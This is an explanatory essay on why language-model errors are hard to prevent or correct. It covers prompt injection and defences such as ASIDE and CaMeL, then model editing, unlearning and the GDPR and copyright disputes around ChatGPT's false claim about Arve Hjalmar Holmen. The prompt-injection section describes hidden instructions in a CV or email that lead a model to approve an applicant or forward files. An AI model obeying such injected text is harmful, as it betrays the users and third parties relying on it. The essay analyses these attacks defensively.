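Suppose someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem misplaces a few words and writes that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for every $n$ above 2 at once. This weaker statement is also true, and a good student could prove it in a few lines. Dividing by $c^n$ gives $(a/c)^n+(b/c)^n=1$, and the left side shrinks as $n$ grows, so it can't equal 1 for two different values of $n$. A proof assistant would accept this proof, and a careless reader might mistake it for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

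Mistakes that make a statement false do less harm, because no proof of it will pass. For example, leaving out the word "positive" makes the statement false, since $0^n+1^n=1^n$. The dangerous mistakes make a statement weaker than intended, or give it conditions that nothing can meet, which makes it vacuously true.

The formal statement of Fermat's theorem is easy to check, because anyone who knows what a power is can compare it with the original. In other areas of mathematics, a one-line statement may rest on hundreds of definitions, any of which could be slightly wrong. Users also have to trust the proof assistant and check that nobody has added an extra axiom. If the model then describes the theorem in English, that description is unchecked.

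Most of what people ask a chatbot has no formal statement. Checking citations against a register would have stopped the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it would not stop a model from misstating what the judge decided in a real case.

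## Whether a language model can keep instructions apart from data

Suppose a recruiter's system instructs a language model to assess whether a CV meets a job's requirements, then adds the text of the CV. The applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model approves it. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows an instruction contained in text it was only supposed to treat as data.

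David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, because of how language models process text.

### Why SQL injection has a fix

SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a template such as "find the customer named ___". If the visitor types part of a command instead of a name, the database may carry it out.

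A *parameterised query* prevents this. The website sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command without the text, so the text can only be used as a value to search for. This holds for every possible text, so the website doesn't have to detect malicious ones.

David C argues that language models can't have an equivalent fix because they don't distinguish data from instructions, and "there is only ever 'next token'". The recruiter's request and the CV both reach the network as tokens. Developers can train a model to treat them differently, but nothing guarantees that it will. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a proper fix like the one for SQL injection, and elsewhere says more firmly that language models are "inherently confusable".

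A database can receive commands and data separately, but a website without parameterised queries sends it the command and the visitor's text as one unmarked string. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the text through a separate channel. Language models currently receive everything in one stream, but this doesn't show that they always must. A second channel works for a database because the database has a fixed rule for handling whatever arrives through it. It is much less clear that a neural network could have such a rule.

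### Whether a model sees only tokens

A language model's output is only a prediction of the next token, but that doesn't mean the model must treat every token in its prompt alike. Developers put special markers around the different parts of a prompt and train models to follow the instructions in some parts but not others, such as those from a recruiter but not those in a CV the recruiter wants assessed.

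This helps, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that such labels don't create a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models infer who wrote a text more from its style than from the labels around it.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn David C's premise into a theorem. A word such as "approve" starts as the same list of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or a CV. Suppose someone has to guess from these numbers which source a token came from, and both sources are equally likely. Even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

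$$P_{\text{error}}=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.8, the guesser is wrong 10% of the time.

A real network can also use each token's position and context, so Pant and colleagues have to assume that some overlap remains in later layers. They add that training covers a finite number of wordings while an attacker has infinitely many to choose from, so good behaviour in training can't guarantee good behaviour on the rest. This is right, but they then conclude that the model fails on some wording, which doesn't follow, because a model may also behave well on wordings it wasn't trained on.

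The theorem is also only indirectly about prompt injection. It concerns whether a model makes the same decision for every text with the same meaning, however the text is worded or encoded. A model that approved every applicant who asked for approval, in any wording, would meet that condition even though it was following instructions in the applicants' text.

The remaining conclusion is that an ordinary transformer's architecture does not guarantee that it will ignore instructions in a CV, which the argument from random weights already shows. Pant and colleagues exempt architectures that keep instructions apart from data, and name ASIDE as an early example.

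### Marking data inside the network

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives a token a different starting list of numbers depending on whether it is in an instruction or in data. The software around the model labels each part of the prompt as one or the other, and a job applicant can't change the label on their CV. For data, the network takes the token's numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, which turns $(x_1,x_2)$ into $(-x_2,x_1)$. If "approve" is (3, 1) in the recruiter's request, it is (−1, 3) in a CV.

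The researchers added ASIDE to six open models with 7 to 13 billion weights and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks, none of which involved attacks. To measure separation, they placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction only when it appears in the instruction part. ASIDE raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points compared with the same models trained with ordinary markers. Most models remained about as useful as before. Mistral 7B, which had the largest gain, became much worse at following instructions on one test but not on another.

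ASIDE also reduced the average success rate of injections hidden in material such as emails and web pages from 14.7% to 4.9%, and of injections hidden in computer code from 15.3% to 8.8%. On two harder tests, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

Many injections still worked, even though the network had the information it needed to reject them. In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier that read the network's internal activations could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the start of processing. On one of the harder tests, injections succeeded against this model 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without ASIDE.

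A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a later part of the network decides whether to obey "approve" by computing a weighted sum of its two numbers. With weights of 1 and 0, the sum is 3 for the recruiter's "approve" and −1 for the applicant's, so the network can obey one and ignore the other. With weights of 1 and 2, the sums are

$$1\times 3+2\times 1=5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1\times(-1)+2\times 3=5$$

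The two lists of numbers differ as much as before, but the network responds to both in the same way. The architecture guarantees that the label is present but not that it has any effect, which depends on the weights. The label did have some effect in the trained models. When Zverev and colleagues gave the injected tokens the numbers used for instructions, the model followed almost twice as many injections.

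A stricter architecture could guarantee by construction that data tokens never influence the output, much as causal masking does for later tokens, but the model could then no longer read the CV. The CV is supposed to change the score, unlike a customer's name in a database, which never needs to change what a command does. The network computes the effects of a real qualification and a hidden instruction with the same weights.

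A low attack success rate is also less reassuring here than a low rate of ordinary errors, because attackers choose the inputs and can keep trying. If each attempt works 4.9% of the time and attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 100 will succeed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which attackers who adapted to the defences got past twelve of them, although the reported attack success rates for most of the twelve were near zero.

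### CaMeL

The system around a model can apply fixed rules even if the network can't. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in a set of messages and tell him that a meeting is at 3pm.

The *privileged* model receives only the user's request. It writes a plan, in a restricted form of Python, to read the messages, extract Bob's address and send him the text. An ordinary program called the interpreter then carries out the plan. It fetches the messages and passes them to the *quarantined* model, which has no access to tools and can return only what the plan specifies, in this case an address. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Before sending the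 message, the interpreter applies a rule that allows or denies the action based on what it is, its details and their tags.

If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger, it may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send files, and the interpreter treats whatever it returns as an address. As with a parameterised query, the system fixes the plan before the untrusted text arrives, so the text can only supply values for the plan.

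A false address in the blank would still send Bob's message to the wrong person. A rule can prevent this by requiring every recipient's address to come from a trusted source, such as the user. But Bob's real address also came from the messages, so the rule blocks the task even when nobody is attacking.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 attack-free tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle things like messages, bank accounts and travel bookings. CaMeL completed 49 tasks. In 22 others, the rules allowed the plan, but the plan didn't do what the user had asked. A better planning model would probably help with these. The rules stopped at least 17 tasks, and a better model may not help much with those, because a task can require something the rules forbid.

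*CapLite* (2026), a related design for small models, measures more directly how much such rules reduce task completion. Removing the program that checks the actions raised the share of tasks completed when there was no attack by 5.6 percentage points, but 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) then succeeded. *Twin Agent* (2026) drops the requirement to plan everything in advance. One model explores the untrusted material and passes short hints to another that can act. This preserves much of an unprotected agent's usefulness and stops many attacks, but offers no formal guarantee.

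A partial copy of CaMeL may not work as well as the full design. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's rules into a gate for agents that type commands into a computer, and the gate barely changed how often attacks succeeded. The paper limits this finding to its adaptation, which left out CaMeL's two-model structure.

### What the rules guarantee

If the rules are right and the interpreter applies them correctly, CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the plan and that no action that breaks a rule will run. This would hold even if the quarantined model had random weights. The guarantee is about the system, so it is compatible with David C's claim about the model. David C also recommends safeguards of this kind and cites the CaMeL paper.

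Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to check what 25 simple agents with various defences guarantee. The proofs compare each agent with one that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text, to determine whether an attacker can learn anything extra from the real agent. The attacker can choose, within some limits, how the model responds to injected text, so a defence can't pass just because the model's training happened to work.

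Marking untrusted text passes this test only if one assumes that the model respects the marking. An agent passes if it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use as soon as it reads untrusted text. This proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action, at a time that doesn't depend on the secret data. David C recommends a similar rule, in which a model that reads someone's text keeps only the privileges that person has.

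A CaMeL-style agent with tags also passed, whatever the quarantined model answered, but only because it blocked the honest reply too. Dongol points out that a system denying every action is secure in this sense, so developers have to check separately that it can do its job.

Another agent used tags and still leaked information. Its plan sent a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Neither number was secret, so the rules allowed the agent to send either, but an injection could make the choice between them depend on private notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to prevent this, which Dongol's proofs don't cover.

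Asking the user to approve the exact text of each message worked better. In Dongol's model, the agent eventually sends every approved message and nothing else, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little. The guarantee would not hold if the user approved only the use of email, because an injection could then make the agent send a different message under that approval.

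CaMeL checks each action just before it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule such as "close every incident ticket you open". Nikolaou and colleagues add a program that checks the whole plan before any of it runs. This program can check rules about order and completion, and it reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 rules for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who has access to a file. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features of Python make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a plan.

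None of this makes the quarantined model's answers accurate. Suppose the recruiter uses CaMeL with a plan to read each CV, ask for a score from 1 to 10, and record it. If the hidden sentence causes the quarantined model to give a 9 instead of a 4, the interpreter records the 9, because it is a valid score and breaks no rule. With suitable rules, the recruiter can be sure that a CV will never make the system email other applicants' files to someone. But CaMeL doesn't guarantee that a score or a summary is fair, so it doesn't fix David C's example.

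### Prompt injection as social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains the problem in terms of social engineering rather than tokens. It argues that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble attempts to deceive a person into doing something harmful. For a filter, recognizing such attacks is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

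OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer sets rules but expects some customers to deceive the worker anyway, so its software also limits how much the worker can refund. A similar safeguard in ChatGPT checks for attempts by the assistant to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

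False data could still mislead a model that kept instructions apart from data. A customer service worker can tell her manager's messages from customers' messages, but a customer can still deceive her with a false story. Similarly, an applicant can invent a degree without hiding any instructions in the CV. A model that labelled every token correctly and never followed instructions from a CV could still treat the degree as real.

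But the comparison doesn't replace the architectural explanation. A recruiter who found "approve this CV for interview" in a CV would be unlikely to mistake it for an order from her boss, but models do make mistakes of that kind. Perfect separation would solve the problem if this confusion were its only cause. ASIDE's rotation gives the model no information about whether a text is honest, so it should have made little difference if deception were the whole problem. It reduced successful attacks in most of the tests, so at least part of the problem seems to come from confusing the two sources.

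The two explanations also support different expectations about better models. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but that using one won't always be feasible or affordable. David C treats the weakness as inherent to language models. Neither expects a complete fix soon. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, *Fortune*).

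They also give similar practical advice, to limit the harm a fooled model can do. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. A recruiter could let the model suggest the order in which to read the CVs and have a person decide whom to interview. Hidden text might then get a CV read sooner, but it couldn't get anyone an interview by itself.

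## Whether a known error can be corrected

A recruiter who makes the final decision herself limits the harm a fooled model can do, but this doesn't change the model. Someone who finds that a model has made a false statement about him usually wants the model itself corrected.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been accused of a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons and trying to murder the third. None of this happened, but the reply correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. The Vienna privacy organization noyb (2025) described the case in a complaint to Norway's data protection authority.

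### Four tests of a correction

A successful correction has to meet four conditions. ChatGPT must stop giving the false answer to Holmen's question. It must also stop giving it when someone words the question differently, for example by asking what happened to Holmen's children. Its answers about other things, including real murder cases, must not change. And the correction must last when the company makes other corrections or replaces the model.

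Checking whether a chatbot still repeats a known error takes many replies, because it usually draws its tokens at random. If a model tells a false story in 5% of its replies, someone who asks 20 times still has a 36% chance of never seeing it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 clean replies in a row. Neowin reports in *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* that it asked ChatGPT the same question and got a neutral answer about people named Arve Holmen who were linked to Norwegian businesses. That is weak evidence of a correction, since the uncorrected model might have given the same answer.

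The tester also has to decide what the right answer is, which for a private person is probably that the model has no reliable information. This makes Holmen's case harder than a wrong birthday, where somebody can supply the right date.

### The comparison with a software bug

People who explain AI to managers and politicians often warn them that its faults, unlike ordinary bugs, may not stay fixed. A model's faults come mostly from its training data, which nobody can read in full. FineWeb, one public collection of training text, would take a person about 85,000 years to read. Developers can train the model further until the fault no longer appears on the prompts they test, but it may still appear on others.

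Suppose an online shop refuses to sell wine to customers who are exactly 18 because a line of its code contains "age > 18" instead of "age ≥ 18". Correcting that line passes all four tests. Every 18-year-old can then buy wine, however they reached the checkout, nothing changes for anyone else, and the correction lasts until someone edits the line again.

Many real bugs are much harder to fix. Willison (2026) quotes Florian Herrengt's description of a team on its fourth attempt to fix one bug, in a project so convoluted that nobody on the team understands it. A working program can also start to fail without anyone changing it. Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026) gives the example of 32-bit versions of Unix, which will stop working in 2038 when they run out of numbers for counting seconds.

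The warning is also too pessimistic about models. Programmers keep a list of inputs that once caused failures and rerun them on every new version, and AI developers can do the same with prompts. Both lists cover only the cases somebody thought to include.

The programmer also has a reason to trust the fix on inputs she never tried, because every customer's age passes through the line she changed. A developer who changes a model's weights has no comparable reason, because the answer about Holmen depends on billions of weights that also help produce answers about everyone else. This makes the second and third tests much harder to pass together. This difficulty applies only to the weights. Developers can correct filters, stored data and search tools as they would any other ordinary software.

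### Rewriting one fact in the weights

*Model editing* is an attempt to change one fact, and nothing else, by changing a few of a model's weights. The best-known method is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It could make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A *PatchLens* user can get a similar result for a single run, but ROME's result lasts because it changes the weights.

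Meng and colleagues first looked for the place in the network where a fact has the most influence. They added noise to the numbers for the subject's name until the model got the answer wrong, then restored the original numbers at one layer and position at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought back the right answer.

ROME edits one table of weights, $W$, in such a layer. It treats the table as a memory in which a list of numbers $k^*$, standing for "Eiffel Tower", retrieves another list $Wk^*$, which carries facts about the tower. ROME searches for a list $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Rome", and then changes the table so that $k^*$ retrieves it:

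$$W'=W+(v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

Here $C$ records which patterns are common in ordinary text, so that the edit can disturb them less. Multiplying both sides by $k^*$ gives $W'k^*=v^*$, as intended. Any other pattern $k$ receives a fraction of the same change:

$$s=\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

If we ignore $C$ and let $k^*$ be (2, 1), the pattern (1, −2) has $s=0$ and receives none of the change, while (1, 1) receives 3/5 of it. $s$ should be close to 1 for a rewording of the edited question and close to 0 for an unrelated question. A rewording that uses the same name will probably produce a similar pattern, but a question about "the father from Trondheim" may not. The edit may also partly affect questions about a different man called Holmen.

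A table with $n$ inputs can hold at most $n$ patterns that don't overlap, and a language model stores far more facts than that, so some patterns must overlap. The overlap may be harmless for one edit. But if 1,000 equal-sized edits each add 1% of their change to the output for the same unrelated pattern, all in the same direction, that output moves ten times as far as one edit moves its intended target.

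### Model editing under realistic conditions

Earlier studies reported that model editing succeeded about 96% of the time. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited open models to correct questions they had actually answered wrongly, then let the edited models answer as they would for a user. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average. Two of the six did very badly, and the other four averaged 52%.

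Most of the difference came from how earlier researchers had tested. They fed the model the right tokens as it generated its answer. One question in the new test is whom Grete Stern married, and the right answer is "Horacio Coppola". Under the earlier method, a model that would have started with another name would still see "Horacio" and could get credit for "Coppola". The earlier researchers also cut off the reply at the length of the right answer, which hid whatever came next. One edited model answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Letting the model decide when to stop reduced ROME's success on Llama-3-8b from 95.4% to 47.8%.

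The table gives results for Llama-3-8b in percent. FT-M is a restricted form of fine-tuning, MEMIT is a successor to ROME designed to edit many facts, and the ROME results come from a corrected version of the method. The last two columns give results from 1,000 edits that Yang and colleagues made one after another.

| Method | One edit, earlier test | One edit, realistic test | Same edit, question reworded | Edits that work after 1,000 | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 |
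|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 56 | 58 | 23 | 0.4 |
| ROME | 99 | 69 | 57 | 0.1 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 97 | 65 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GRACE | 100 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| WISE | 91 | 12 | 14 | 7 | 10 |

ROME passes the first two tests more often than not. It also passes the third at first, since a single edit did little damage to unrelated answers, but it fails the fourth completely. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches, the first batch worked well until later batches disrupted it. MEMIT did better when it made all 1,000 edits at once, but neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on this model with any batch size.

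GRACE keeps its edits outside the original weights and applies them only when a question closely matches an edited one, so it changed almost nothing and preserved every unrelated answer. It succeeded 99.2% of the time when Yang and colleagues asked exactly the edited question and cut off the reply at the right length, but only 0.3% of the time when they put an instruction in front of the question. A correction that works only for one exact wording would be of little use to Holmen, because he can't control how his neighbours phrase their questions.

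These models are old and have only 7 or 8 billion weights, so the percentages may not apply to the much larger models behind ChatGPT. The interference between edits is more worrying than the individual percentages, because a company with a billion users would receive far more than 1,000 requests.

### Training the model again

Developers can also fine-tune a model on corrected answers, normally mixed with many ordinary examples to protect its other abilities. Because of this mixing, ordinary fine-tuning would probably work better than FT-M, which collapsed after 1,000 separate edits. Training a model to abstain when it knows little about a private individual could stop the story about Holmen and many unreported ones, if the model abstains in the right cases.

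Retraining from scratch is the most expensive option, and it works best for errors copied from the training data. If a newspaper had wrongly reported that Holmen was a murderer, engineers could remove the article and train a new model without it. But nobody has pointed to such an article. Jansen explains in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that hallucinations are new information, not copies of mistakes in the training data. A model that had never seen Holmen's name could still invent a story about him.

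Companies replace their models every few months. A replacement may happen to give a better answer about Holmen, but it also discards any edits made to the old weights. To make a correction last, developers have to keep the corrected examples and test questions and reuse them for each new model.

*Unlearning* tries to get the effect of removing documents without retraining from scratch. One common version continues training with the loss

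$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-\lambda L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text and stays good at predicting the rest. A model can then seem to have forgotten something that is still in its weights.

In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and then tested them on others in the set that couldn't be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on these other facts. The fine-tuning hadn't taught them the answers, so the answers must have survived the unlearning.

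Another 2024 study, *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, recovered unlearned material without new training. Companies often store weights with less precision to save memory. Models that had kept about 21% of the unwanted knowledge after unlearning had 83% once their weights were rounded to four bits. Unlearning may change a weight so little that rounding erases the difference, as when 0.52 becomes 0.49 and both round to 0.5.

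Both results concern material the model had learned from its training text. In Holmen's case, it could have learned only the true details that way, such as his home town. Unlearning those would leave the model with even less information about him, and its output might still include a made-up crime.

### Filters and search

A filter on the finished reply is easy to build and doesn't change the weights. It could block every reply that contains Holmen's full name. This would pass the first test at once and would still work if the model were replaced. But a question that describes him without naming him could get past the filter, which would also block true statements about him and about anyone who shares his name. A narrower filter could block the name only in replies that mention murder, but it would also block an accurate summary of noyb's complaint.

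The repair ChatGPT actually received was search, which OpenAI introduced for all users and not specifically for Holmen. According to an AFP report in Dawn (2025), noyb said that ChatGPT now searches the internet and no longer identifies him as a murderer, but that the false information remains in the system. Search works well for reworded questions as long as ChatGPT runs a search and finds the right pages. It leaves answers about other people's birthdays unchanged or improves them. If the search fails or a user switches it off, the model answers from its weights again. Most online material about Holmen is now coverage of the false story, so the model also has to interpret that coverage correctly.

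If a model gets someone's birthday wrong, a company could keep a small table of verified corrections. Whenever a prompt mentions that person, ordinary code would add the right date to the text the model reads. The model might still ignore the date, but the company could correct the table in seconds and reuse it with a new model.

### What noyb asked for

noyb had already complained to the Austrian regulator in April 2024 on behalf of a public figure. Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that he had asked ChatGPT for his birthday and repeatedly received a wrong date. By noyb's account, OpenAI told him that it could not correct the date. It could filter replies to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking all information about him.

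OpenAI's answer was reasonable as a statement about the weights, because nobody in 2024 had a reliable way to change one date and nothing else. The results of Yang and colleagues support this. But a table of corrections or a search tool can supply the right date without changing the weights, so the answer was too strong as a statement about the product.

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Other articles give people the right to get a copy of their personal data and to have errors in it corrected. In May 2024 a taskforce of European regulators wrote in its report on ChatGPT that a company can't use technical impossibility as an excuse for not complying. How much a company has to do for one person is still open to argument,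 because the law requires only "reasonable" steps.

In the Norwegian complaint, noyb asks the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also asks for a temporary limit on processing his data and suggests a fine. Holmen had first complained to OpenAI himself and received a template answer.

Deleting the output is easy if it means deleting the saved conversation, which was still available when noyb filed the complaint. The result of fine-tuning is less certain. If the regulator orders it, someone will have to decide how many replies without the error, to how many wordings of the question, count as compliance.

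noyb also quotes OpenAI's warning that, because machine learning is probabilistic, its output may not always reflect real people or facts. It concludes that OpenAI has in essence admitted that its model can't comply with the accuracy principle. This is the weakest step in the complaint. The warning concerns how often the model makes mistakes, and a model that makes mistakes at some rate can still stop making a particular one. noyb assumes as much itself when it asks for an order to fine-tune.

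Neither complaint appears to have led to a decision. According to noyb's log of the first case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator concluded in September 2024 that it didn't have sole jurisdiction, and a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission had the case by January 2025. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as pending two years and five months after noyb filed it. Jansen wrote in October 2026 that the Irish regulator was now handling Holmen's complaint too.

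So far, the course of both cases has depended on where OpenAI has an office. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI has a subsidiary in Dublin. noyb had argued that the Dublin office was only pro forma and that OpenAI made the real decisions about ChatGPT in the United States. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that other investigations into ChatGPT's launch may have been absorbed or frozen because of the same rule.

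### Whether a model contains personal data

When noyb objects that false information remains in the system, it assumes that a model can contain information about a person. European regulators disagree about whether it can.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. A name enters the model as fragments such as "M" and "ia", and training turns the relations between fragments into weights. No single fragment or weight identifies anyone. The authority concluded that people can't demand correction of the model itself, but can still demand correction of a chatbot's outputs.

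The argument about fragments would wrongly exclude a photograph of Holmen on a computer, which is personal data even though it is a list of numbers, none of which identifies him by itself. The test is whether someone can get information about him from the whole. The Hamburg authority did discuss extraction, but considered that it would usually take disproportionate effort.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different approach in a December 2024 opinion. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chances of extracting that data from the model and of obtaining it through ordinary prompts are both insignificant. Regulators therefore have to look at tests of the particular model, rather than assume that all models contain personal data or that none do. The evidence on unlearning is relevant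 to those tests because a model that reveals nothing under ordinary prompts may reveal a great deal after fine-tuning or rounding.

The disagreement matters less for Holmen than it seems to, because he could complain about the output under either view. But a good filter would be a complete remedy if Hamburg is right, and might not be if the model itself contains personal data.

Jansen raises the prior question of whether an invented statement about a real person is personal data, and suggests that the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT's account of Holmen used his full name and true details, and presented the rest as news, so it would be hard to call it fiction. This argument depends on how a reader would understand the text, not on what the model's weights contain.

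### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite results within a week on a similar question about copyright. In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine authors. Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law* reports that the court treated memorization inside the model as reproduction. In London, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images that Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy of the agency's photographs.

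The London court relied on a description of the computation. According to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the court found that training on Getty's pictures had altered the weights, but that the weights held learned patterns and features and never stored the pictures.

But the description mattered because the case had become so narrow. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains that Getty had dropped its claim about training because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It had also dropped its claim about the pictures the model produces. The remaining claim relied on a rule against importing or dealing in an article that is an "infringing copy". The judge accepted that a model could be an article even though it is intangible. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability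 AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) shows that, by closing arguments, the dispute was about an article that was made with the help of infringing copies but never contained them. The judge held that such an article is not an infringing copy, so her decision doesn't settle what would happen if a claimant proved that a model could reproduce a particular photograph.

GEMA won a second case in Munich on July 31, 2026, against the music generator Suno. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that a model copies a song if the original can be extracted from it. It compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards part of the original. In The Freelance's view, this directly contradicts the London ruling.

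The two courts described models differently, but they also applied different laws to different evidence. The comparison with an MP3 works only for songs the model can reproduce, and there are many in its training data that it can't. A model can store one work and not another, so whether models store their training data is a poor question for a court to answer in general. The Munich approach also does little to help Holmen. As far as anyone knows, the false story about him was never in the training data, so the model had no original to memorize.

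None of these rulings is final. GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators* confirms that OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. In London, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal hearing is scheduled for November 2026.

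PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the court found six works stored in the parameters of Suno's model. It ordered Suno to stop storing them there and to stop offering the model in Germany. A filter that blocks the songs would leave the parameters unchanged. Suno could train a new model without the six works or try to make the current one unlearn them. If it chose unlearning, it would have to show that the songs don't come back when someone fine-tunes the model or rounds its weights.
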